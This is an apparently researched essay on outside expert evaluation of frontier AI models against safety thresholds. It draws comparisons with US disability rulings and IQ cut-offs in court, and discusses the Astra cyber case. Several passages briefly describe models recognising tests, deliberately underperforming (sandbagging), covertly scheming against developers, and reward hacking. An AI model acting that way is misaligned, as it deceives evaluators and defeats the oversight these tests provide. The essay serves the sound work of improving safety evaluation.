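# Independent expert judgement on whether AI systems meet defined safety thresholds

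## What is being judged, and who judges it

A safety threshold for an AI system is a written criterion that the system either meets or does not, with a consequence attached. For example, if a model can do a specified dangerous task, the company that built it must add safeguards or hold back the release. At present, the company itself usually decides whether its system has crossed the threshold. Independent expert judgement means that outside experts test the system, or check the company's reasoning about it, before anyone decides.

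The systems being judged are frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed the best so far. The company that builds such a model, called the developer, trains a very large neural network on text, code and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Nobody specifies the model's abilities one by one. A model that is good at repairing software may also be good at breaking into it, and the developer finds this out mostly by testing the model.

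### How thresholds trigger safeguards

Developers began to publish policies containing such thresholds in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025. Nine of the policies included capability thresholds. All twelve included safeguards on deployment, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

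A developer typically starts from a threat model, a plausible route from the AI system to catastrophic harm. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer then asks what capabilities a model would need to make that route possible, and sets the threshold there. In the version of OpenAI's policy that METR compared, a model at the High level needs robust safeguards before release, and a model at the next level, Critical, needs them even during development.

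The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes two stages. In the first, a capability assessment, the developer asks whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer applies safeguards and then asks whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outsider might help at either stage. The two stages can give different results, since a model may have very dangerous capabilities but strong safeguards, or less dangerous capabilities but weak safeguards.

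By default, the developer's own teams carry out both stages, so the same company writes the criterion, runs the tests, interprets the results and rules on them. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments complement this internal work rather than replace it. Governments have begun to regulate safety documentation. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds and to comply with it. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found no law that requires outside evaluation; the EU's AI Act only recommends it. In September 2026, six technology companies made a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

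### What a capability evaluation does

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model questions or tasks and analyse what it does with them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the institute took its present name in February 2025, covers four main methods:

- **Automated questions.** The model answers a large set of questions, and a second language model grades the answers against a marking scheme that human experts wrote.
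- **Agent tasks.** The testers give the model software tools and a job with many steps. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, it must find something hidden in a target computer system.
- **Expert red teaming.** Specialists spend time with the model, probing what it will and can do.
- **Human uplift studies.** Researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

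Automated tests take days, while full red teaming or an uplift study can take several weeks, so the institute planned to run the automated tests first and the slower ones when something looked worrying. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

None of these methods directly measures the danger that the threshold describes. Testers cannot ethically let a novice try to release a pathogen with a model's help, so they use harmless stand-ins, and someone then has to argue from the stand-in to the real danger. The stages of that argument have separate names here. If a model solves 14 of 20 hacking exercises, that result is a *finding*. An expert who infers that the model would be of real use to an unskilled attacker gives an *opinion*. The company officer who rules that the model has crossed the threshold, and that the release must wait, makes a *determination*.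 Two people can agree on the finding and still disagree about the opinion or the determination.

A low score can mean that a model is weak or that testers failed to draw out its full abilities. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model to show the most it can do. They may reword the instructions, adjust the settings that govern how varied its answers are, train it further on similar problems, get round the safeguards that make it refuse, or build software around it so that it can use the internet and try repeatedly. A determined attacker could do many of the same things, so a test without them may make the model seem safer than it is. But if testers train a model on the same tasks they later score, they will overrate it. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to eliciting a model's full capabilities. According to METR's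 tally, two companies, Magic and xAI, set capability thresholds in their policies but did not state that they intended to elicit full capabilities when testing against them.

Another problem is *evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. It might act more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. NPR quotes an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who believes the field is losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models think nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue long-term goals. Mallen also thinks it is very hard to make test results informative about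 anything beyond the test setting.

### Who the outside assessors are

An assessor is an outside person or organisation that judges a system or a developer's safety claims. The field is small, and much of it is nonprofit.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what models can do autonomously, investigates incidents, and reviews developers' risk assessments. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

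Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, by which it means models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Its *Scheming research* lists work including a December 2024 study of six frontier models, several of which proved capable of scheming when the researchers strongly nudged them towards a goal. In July 2026 Apollo reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage.

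*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task). SecureBio, also a nonprofit, evaluates what models can do in biology.

State bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test models for their governments. They can draw on national security expertise and information that a nonprofit would struggle to obtain, which matters when they have to judge what a real attacker lacks.

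Commercial firms are also involved. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, works with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That makes Goodfire's role closer to specialist help than to a check on the company, although it will also publish its findings.

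Most of these organisations used to work from outside, often with a few days' access to a model just before release. In autumn 2026 developers began taking on *embedded assessors*, who work inside the company for a period with some of the access its staff have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware and office space at Anthropic. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the access was much less than an employee's.

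Assessors working inside a company can also examine more. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks that embedded evaluators assess serious incidents and the companies' training, deployment and oversight practices as well as the models. An assessor may need to examine most of these to judge whether safeguards are good enough, but needs only some of them to assess a model against a capability threshold.

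### Four roles

People tend to call all of this "evaluation", but outsiders may be doing quite different jobs, at least four of which need to be distinguished.

A *tester* examines the system directly and reports findings. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-5, for example, outside groups tested it for behaviors including long-running autonomous work, deception and hacking. OpenAI says that outside teams use their own methods in this open-ended testing, which supplements the evaluations OpenAI's policy requires.

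A *reviewer* examines someone else's argument, which may be a risk report or a safety case. In a risk report, a developer publishes its case and evidence about how much risk its models pose. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewer may rerun a few of the developer's tests, ask whether the tests measure what they should, or look for gaps in the reasoning from results to conclusion. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report using the published text, internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer who finds the argument poor has not shown that the model is dangerous, because the argument's conclusion may still be true.

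An *expert witness* helps a decision-maker with the parts of a question that need specialist knowledge, and the decision-maker sets the question. AI assessment has rarely worked this way so far, because developers mostly arrange the work and receive the results themselves. Litigation could change that. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents that the state's attorney general called a loss of control. A court hearing such a case may well want its own experts or have to choose between the experts each party brings.

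The *decision-maker* has authority to rule on the threshold and to act on the ruling. This could be a company officer, a regulator, a tribunal or a court. Of the four roles, this one matters most in practice, because excellent work in the other three can have no effect if the decision-maker disregards it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

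One organisation can hold several roles. METR, for example, tests models, reviews risk reports and now has staff inside two developers, but it does not decide whether a model meets a safety threshold.

### How a disability claim divides the work

Other institutions, such as disability benefits programs, have divided up this kind of work for decades. Under US law, a person is disabled if a physical or mental impairment prevents them from doing any "substantial gainful activity". The impairment must also have lasted at least twelve months, or be likely to last that long or end in death. The Social Security Administration's guide for health professionals, *Disability Evaluation Under Social Security*, adds that medical evidence must establish the impairment and that a claimant's statement about symptoms is not enough.

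Imagine a warehouse worker with a damaged spine who applies for benefits. The agency asks five questions in a set order and stops as soon as one of them settles the case. The regulation, Social Security Administration's *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025), gives them as follows:

1. Is she doing substantial gainful activity now? If so, she is not disabled, whatever her medical condition.
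2. Does she have a severe impairment, or a combination of impairments, that meets the duration rule? "Severe" means that it significantly limits her ability to do basic work activities. If she has none, she is not disabled.
3. Does the impairment meet or equal an entry in the agency's published listings? If so, she is disabled, and her age, education and work experience do not come into it.
4. Can she still do her past work? The agency first assesses her "residual functional capacity", meaning what she can still do despite the impairment. If that covers her old job, she is not disabled.
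5. Given the same capacity and her age, education and experience, could she adjust to other work? If she could, she is not disabled. If she could not, she is.

The third step looks most like a capability threshold, because matching a written description is enough to decide the case. The last two resemble a developer's second-stage question about remaining risk, whose answer depends on both the system and the circumstances in which people will use it.

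Several people handle the worker's claim. Her treating doctor knows her best, and the Social Security Administration regards a claimant's own medical sources as usually the best evidence of how serious an impairment is. If that evidence is insufficient, a state agency can buy a consultative examination. It prefers to use the treating doctor for this too, but it may pay an independent examiner a set fee instead. A medical consultant then reviews the file, usually without contact with her. The consultant normally makes the first determination together with a disability examiner, who despite the title is an official who does not examine patients.

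If the worker loses, a different team reconsiders the claim. After that, she can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who may call a medical expert from a roster to testify or answer written questions. Under Social Security Administration rules, the judge reviews the evidence and makes the findings of fact and conclusions of law. She can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council, and after that to a federal court.

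This process includes all four roles. The independent examiner is a tester, the consultant is a reviewer, the medical expert is a witness, and the judge decides. The roles are not fully separate, because the consultant who reviews the file at the first stage also shares in the ruling, but by the time of a hearing the expert advises and someone else decides. In AI, the developer's own evaluation team is in roughly the same position as the treating doctor. It knows the case best, but has a relationship that may colour its view. AI mostly lacks a judge who is not also a party to the case.

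Judging whether an AI model meets a safety threshold resembles judging a worker's claim for benefits in four ways. Experts must infer something they cannot observe directly, such as how much pain a worker could bear through a shift or what a model would do in the hands of a capable attacker. They must apply an existing written criterion, which may fit the case badly. Much of their evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. And they must rule even when the evidence is thin, because without a ruling the worker gets no benefits and the developer must still either release the model or hold it back. Medical panels, clinical trials and courts share enough of these features to be worth studying too.

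The comparison with disability claims has limits. A claimant gains if the agency finds the criterion met and so has a reason to exaggerate an impairment, whereas a developer usually gains if its model falls short of the threshold and so has a reason to miss a dangerous ability. The model is closer to the body under examination than to the claimant, but the developer can copy, retrain or alter it the day after the examination ends.

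## A threshold that an expert can apply

Two experts can check each other's judgement of a model only if they apply the same criterion in the same way. Whoever writes the criterion therefore has to settle five things:

1. the property, meaning what it is about the system that matters;
2. the measure, meaning what the assessor observes as a stand-in for the property;
3. the cut-off on that measure;
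4. the test conditions, including which version of the system the assessor tests and how much effort goes into elicitation;
5. how sure the assessor must be before reporting that the system falls on one side of the cut-off.

The Social Security Administration's listing for intellectual disorder is a compact example. The property is an intellectual impairment that was present before age 22 and is severe enough to keep an adult from any gainful work. The measures are an IQ score and a rating of how well the person copes in four areas, such as concentrating and dealing with other people. The cut-off is an IQ of 70 or below, or of 71 to 75 with a verbal or performance score of 70 or below. The person must also have an "extreme" limitation in one of the four areas or a "marked" limitation in two. The test conditions are that the examiner must use a standardised test and give it individually. The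 fifth part, the standard of proof, comes from the agency's general rule that the evidence must make a finding more likely than not.

The listing is a proxy for inability to work that officials can check faster and more consistently, and the agency has two safeguards in case the proxy is a poor one. First, a claimant who doesn't "meet" a listing by satisfying every criterion in it can still "medically equal" one if her condition is at least as severe and lasting as a listed condition. She might lack one required finding but have others of equal medical weight, have an unlisted condition that closely resembles a listed one, or have several conditions that together are as severe. Second, if the warehouse worker with the damaged spine neither meets nor equals a listing, officials can't conclude from this that she is fit for work, and they go on to ask what work she can still do.

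Developers tend to treat a high score on a proxy for a capability threshold as a reason to add new safeguards, and a low score as a reason to add none. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly addresses this problem by committing the company to estimate the remaining risk from each threat, as well as to report which thresholds it thinks it has crossed.

### The wording of current AI thresholds

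Anthropic based its original 2023 policy on what its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls if-then commitments. How well an outsider can apply such a commitment depends on how the threshold in its "if" clause is worded.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background, but it does not quantify "significantly". A human uplift study could estimate how much more often novices succeed at related laboratory tasks with the model's help, but an assessor would still have to decide how large an increase is significant.

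A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new kinds of weapon. Anthropic's footnotes specify much of what an assessor would otherwise have to guess. The attackers are a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The specialists they would otherwise need number in the hundreds worldwide. The comparison is with a world that has only the best models of 2023, and the harm is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Two assessors can at least picture the same team, but the harmless tasks used for testing are very different from that team's work. In the automated tests relevant to CB-2 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 had to design RNA sequences and predict whether the altered shell of a virus used in gene therapy would still package its contents.

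The threshold for AI research has the most numbers in it and has still given Anthropic the most trouble. The company will treat the threshold as met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress reaches double the expected pace, and also double the fastest pace that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without much AI help. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.

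"Double" means as much progress in one year as two years would otherwise bring. If the usual yearly gain were ninefold, doubling the pace would make it 81-fold. An assessor therefore has to measure AI progress as a whole, forecast what would have happened anyway, and judge what caused any difference. Anthropic revised the wording in April 2026 because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. It revised the wording again in July to address a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, keeping the overall pace constant. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the trend might continue unchanged. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

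An earlier, lower threshold was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Two weeks after the February report, Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more measurable thresholds may be sensible.

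OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

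| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Clearest part | Vaguest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Help people with basic training make and use a known type of weapon | Who the user is | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace rare specialists in developing a new weapon | The attackers' resources and the scale of harm | "Functionally substitute" |
| Anthropic AI research | Replace the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | The cost limit and the doubling | Whether AI caused the speed-up |
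| OpenAI High cyber | Remove limits on the scale of attacks | Automation of whole operations | "Reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI Critical cyber | Break into many hardened systems, or plan and run new kinds of attack on them | No human intervention in finding and building exploits | "Many" and "novel" |

All five definitions describe the property fairly well, but none names a test, sets the conditions for one, or states how sure the assessor must be. Anthropic leaves these open on purpose, saying it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle the question. That may be reasonable while tests go out of date within months, but it means an outside expert has to supply these three of the five parts, and another expert may choose differently.

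### When a score falls near the line

American courts have had to decide how to apply a precise cut-off to an imprecise measure. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) the US Supreme Court barred states from executing people with intellectual disability, but let the states define the disability. Florida's courts set a strict IQ cut-off of 70. A prisoner who scored 71 could not present other evidence of disability, such as difficulties in daily life. The courts accepted scores ranging from 71 to 80 for one prisoner, Freddie Hall.

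If someone could take an IQ test many times without learning from it, the scores would still vary. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of that variation. Psychologists calculate it from the spread of scores in the population (the standard deviation) and the test's reliability, a number from 0 to 1 for how consistent its scores are:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

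IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, so a test with a reliability of 0.97 has a standard error of about 2.6 points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors, or 5 points, either side of the score, so a score of 71 is compatible with a true score from about 66 to 76.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Florida could not ignore this error and must let a prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error present other evidence. The Court did not move the line to 75. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that Florida already let prisoners reduce error by submitting several scores.

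The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it succeeds in at least 50% of attempts at a certain kind of hacking task, and it succeeds in 22 of 50. Its score is 44%, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard method for proportions, is about 31% to 58%. The model's true success rate could well be over half. The assessor can report that the test did not show a crossing, but not that it showed the model to be below the threshold.

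With 50 attempts and this method, she could report "not crossed" only if the model passed 18 or fewer, and "crossed" only if it passed 32 or more. Any result from 19 to 31 is inconclusive. If the success rate stayed at 44%, she would need about 270 attempts to bring the top of the interval below 50%. These figures also assume that the attempts are independent. She would learn less from ten attempts at each of five tasks than from single attempts at 50 different tasks.

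"Crossed" and "not crossed" describe the model, whereas "cannot be ruled out" describes the evidence and is compatible with either being true. What should happen after a finding of "cannot be ruled out" depends on who has the burden of proof, which depends on how bad each kind of error would be. A developer benefits from poor testing if it adds safeguards only after someone proves that the model has crossed the threshold, but poor testing delays its release if it adds them unless someone shows that the model is below the threshold.

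The interval accounts only for chance. If testers use clumsy instructions, or the model deliberately underperforms, all 50 attempts will be affected and running 220 more will not help. Anthropic once tried to allow for this kind of error by designing tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from the danger level. It dropped this buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure, and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

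### How Astra went from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's public assessment of one model went from uncertain to definite in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet it.

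The evidence became more convincing as the tests moved closer to the property. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

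This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, and it is easier to interpret than a low score. One working attack on a hardened browser shows that the model can carry out such an attack at least once, whereas any number of failed attempts might be the testers' fault. OpenAI also had an incentive to reach the opposite conclusion. It is less clear how the evidence satisfies the threshold's wording, because OpenAI described successes against a browser and an operating system but did not explain how many systems count as "many". An expert could agree that Astra belongs at Critical without knowing what weaker result would have kept it at High.

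In the same week, Anthropic made two less clear-cut judgements about Mythos 5.1. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A reader cannot tell whether that means a one-in-twenty or a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and if it is one in three, "cannot be ruled out" would be more accurate. In a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because models had apparently reached the top of the test's range and the targets were simulated people. Both are fair criticisms of the test, but if a high score cannot show that a model has crossed the threshold, assessors should know that before they run the test, and they should be equally wary of treating a low score as reassuring.

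### Several scores and a professional standard

Hall's case left open what evidence should count when a score is near the threshold. Texas's highest criminal court used a list of seven factors that it had drawn up in 2004, including whether the prisoner could lie effectively in his own interest. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017) the Supreme Court rejected the list because it had no basis in medical practice. It also faulted the Texas court for weighing the prisoner's strengths, such as mowing lawns and playing pool for money, against his difficulties, when clinicians look mainly at the difficulties.

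Someone assessing an AI model could make a similar mistake by letting its weaknesses offset its dangerous strengths. A model that miscounts the items in a list may still write a working exploit. But the remedy in *Moore* is harder to copy, because the Supreme Court could point to clinical manuals that most of the profession accepted, and AI evaluation has no equivalent. If a developer invented seven factors for deciding whether a model "functionally substitutes" for a specialist, a court would have little to compare them with.

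The issue in the next case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hamm v. Smith*, was whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several IQ scores. Joseph Smith, a prisoner on Alabama's death row, had taken five tests, and PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* reports scores from 72 to 78.

Smith may fall below the line if a court looks at his scores one at a time, but probably does not if it pools them. With a standard error of 2.6 points, his lowest score of 72 has a 95% range of about 67 to 77, so a true score of 70 or below is quite possible. But his five scores run from 72 to 78, so they must average at least 73.2. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 2.6 divided by √5, or about 1.2 points, and even the lowest possible average has a 95% range that starts just under 71. This pooled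 estimate depends on the errors being independent, and they may not be, because practice can raise a person's later scores and a test with outdated norms can inflate a score.

The experts in the case also reached different conclusions from the same scores and records, according to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). News From The States' *US Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate execution* reports that the federal appeals court had relied on Smith's adaptive functioning as well as his scores when it ruled for him. His lawyers said he did arithmetic at a kindergarten level at the time of his crime.

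The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025 but dismissed it on 21 May 2026 without answering the question. The Arc's *Hamm v. Smith Explained* reports that the court voted five to four to dismiss the case as one it should not have taken. The unsigned opinion gave no reason. Justice Sotomayor explained that the parties had not presented enough evidence on how to assess multiple scores, according to Disability Scoop's *Supreme Court Punts On Deciding How Intellectual Disability Is Defined* (2026). KPLC's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama death penalty case* (2026) reports that Justice Alito replied in dissent that the lack of a decision made an unclear issue more confusing. The ruling for Smith stands, and he will probably spend the rest of his life in prison.

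When developers run a dozen tests on a model and some results fall on each side of a threshold, they have to decide whether the model meets it. Averaging the results reduces chance error but doesn't correct a flaw that all the tests share, such as leaving in place safety training that makes the model refuse dangerous tasks. A usable threshold therefore needs a rule for combining results, written before the results come in.

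### Bright lines or judgement

Experts on AI policy want thresholds that outsiders can check, but they are less sure that thresholds need numbers. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's network of AI specialists, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Some average scores were:

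| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainties | 1.38 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds them | 1.28 |
| The limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Thresholds should be numerical, or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
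| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Nearly a third of the participants neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. On average, they were also neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold, defined by the probability and severity of harm, should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on release. The main reason was that nobody can yet estimate those risks reliably. They were much firmer about "red lines", meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They thought a company should pause development and deployment if its model crosses one (1.27).

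All the survey's questions were optional, and none directly asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which Schuett and colleagues admit may have suggested that they are. The answers also predate every model discussed here. Still, it makes sense that people who were unenthusiastic about numerical criteria supported verification. An outsider can check a verbal criterion if it comes with an agreed test and agreed conditions, which a numerical criterion also needs.

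The best argument for a bright line is that a developer cannot easily talk itself out of one. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crossed a developer's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He would like companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count, and he also expects them to act when a model is obviously risky but technically under the line. Anthropic's July revision would worry people who hold this view, because it settled an ambiguity in the less demanding direction. However, Anthropic gave a reason for the change, and in its September system card it rates Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers.

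The argument for judgement is that fixed tests go out of date. Anthropic stopped using pre-specified evaluations in 2024 because they could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. A published cut-off also becomes a target, and most experts in the survey accepted that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it (1.20). *Hall* shows how a sharp cut-off on a noisy measure can give a confident answer that the measure does not support.

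I think the disability listings offer the better approach, because they use a cut-off and judgement for different purposes. A developer could name a test, its conditions and a cut-off, and require the safeguards for any result above the cut-off or within the margin of error below it. Experts could also find that a model "equals" the threshold in a way the test didn't cover. To release a model without the safeguards, the developer would need both a result below that margin and an expert opinion that the test was fair. The cut-off would limit the developer's discretion to exempt its own model from the safeguards.

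## What an expert may say, and what is left to the decision-maker

Even if a developer writes a threshold well, getting from a test score to a ruling takes two steps. An outside expert infers from the score what the model could do in real use, and then someone rules on whether that ability meets the written criterion. The expert may be qualified for only the first step.

Findings, opinions and determinations differ in how they can be challenged. You can challenge a finding by rerunning the test or reading the logs, and an opinion by disputing its reasoning or bringing in another expert. Only someone with the authority to do so can overturn a determination. A determination also has consequences that the other two lack, such as compulsory safeguards.

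### The Astra case at all three levels

OpenAI's testers observed GPT-6 Astra escape from a hardened browser and take control of an operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, describes tests in which Astra exploited several previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed. Some were in mobile systems and widely used software.

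OpenAI inferred from its own tests that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and build attacks on them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Testers saw the model succeed only against particular targets, and people who know how such targets resemble other systems judged that the ability would carry over. OpenAI then determined that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

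OpenAI offered the inference as an explanation of what the determination means, but it differs slightly from the threshold. The threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in "critical" systems, and the explanation omits both phrases. It also includes the phrase "without human intervention", which is stricter than having nobody guide each step. OpenAI was probably simplifying for general readers, and Astra could also qualify under the threshold's alternative condition, which concerns planning and carrying out whole attacks. But an outside expert could agree with the whole explanation and still be unsure whether Astra meets the threshold.

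Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, using "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, which the company's board can reverse. The advisory group may ask for independent expert opinions, which become one part of the evidence and are not binding.

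An expert's opinion can have effects before anyone makes a determination. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security around Astra when it could not yet rule out Critical capability and had not classified the model. Under OpenAI's framework, work on safeguards starts once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Experts can give a provisional opinion more comfortably if it leads to provisional measures.

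### Issues reserved to the agency

US disability law separates the three levels more strictly than any AI developer does. The Social Security Administration's *§ 404.1513. Categories of evidence* defines "objective medical evidence" as medical signs and laboratory findings. A "medical opinion" is a statement about what the claimant can still do and how the impairment limits her, for instance in lifting, concentrating or coping with heat. For claims filed since 27 March 2017, a diagnosis belongs to a separate category from medical opinions, presumably because two people with the same damaged disc may be able to do very different amounts of work.

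A doctor may also write that the claimant "is disabled". Under the Social Security Administration's *§ 404.1520b. How we consider evidence*, this statement concerns an issue reserved to the Commissioner, the head of the agency. Such statements are "inherently neither valuable nor persuasive", and officials don't discuss them in their decisions. The same rule applies to statements that the claimant has a severe impairment, that her condition meets a listing, or that she can't do her past work. It even applies when a doctor describes her capacity in the agency's own terms, such as "sedentary work", instead of describing what she can do.

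The warehouse worker's doctor could put almost everything he knows in a usable form, and so could someone assessing a model:

| Reserved to the agency | What the doctor can say instead | A similar statement about a model |
|---|---|---|
| She is disabled | She can't sit for more than 20 minutes or stand for more than ten | It can break out of an up-to-date browser without help (instead of "it is Critical") |
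| She can do sedentary work | She can lift ten pounds occasionally and use both hands normally | It can take over a small company's network from start to finish (instead of "it is High") |
| She meets the listing for spinal disorders | A scan shows a compressed nerve, and she needs a walker | Science graduates completed a harmless laboratory task twice as often with its help (instead of "it has reached CB-1") |

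The rule used to be milder. According to the Social Security Administration's instructions to staff, officials handling older claims can never treat a doctor's statement on a reserved issue as controlling, but they must explain how they considered it. If they can't tell what the statement is based on, they must make every reasonable effort to ask the doctor. For newer claims, they don't have to discuss the statement at all. The federal appeals court in *Dennis Jones v. Leland Dudek* confirmed in 2025 that the newer rule applies even when the statement is part of a medical opinion. Officials must still explain how well supported the rest of the opinion is and how consistent it is with other evidence.

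Doctors often put both kinds of statement in one letter, which causes disputes. In a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit (2025), a claimant conceded that the judge could reject, without explanation, a statement that she was unable to work, but argued that the judge should have considered the rest of the letter. An assessor who opens with "this model is too dangerous to release" risks having the decision-maker disregard the useful pages that follow.

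The best reason for the American rule is that a doctor who writes "disabled" may be using a different definition from the legal one. The legal definition depends on age, education and what other jobs exist, and a spinal surgeon has no special knowledge of these. An official who reads the word can't tell which definition the surgeon used. An AI expert creates the same problem by calling a model "dangerous" or "Critical" without defining the term.

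But the agency doesn't treat the reserved questions as outside medical expertise. Its own medical consultants may conclude that a claimant meets a listing, and officials who decide the claim at a later stage treat that conclusion as evidence. Because the consultants work with the listings every day, the agency knows what they mean when they say a claimant meets one. This suggests that an outside expert could usefully say whether an AI system meets a threshold if she showed that she was applying the written criterion and not one of her own.

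### The ultimate issue in court

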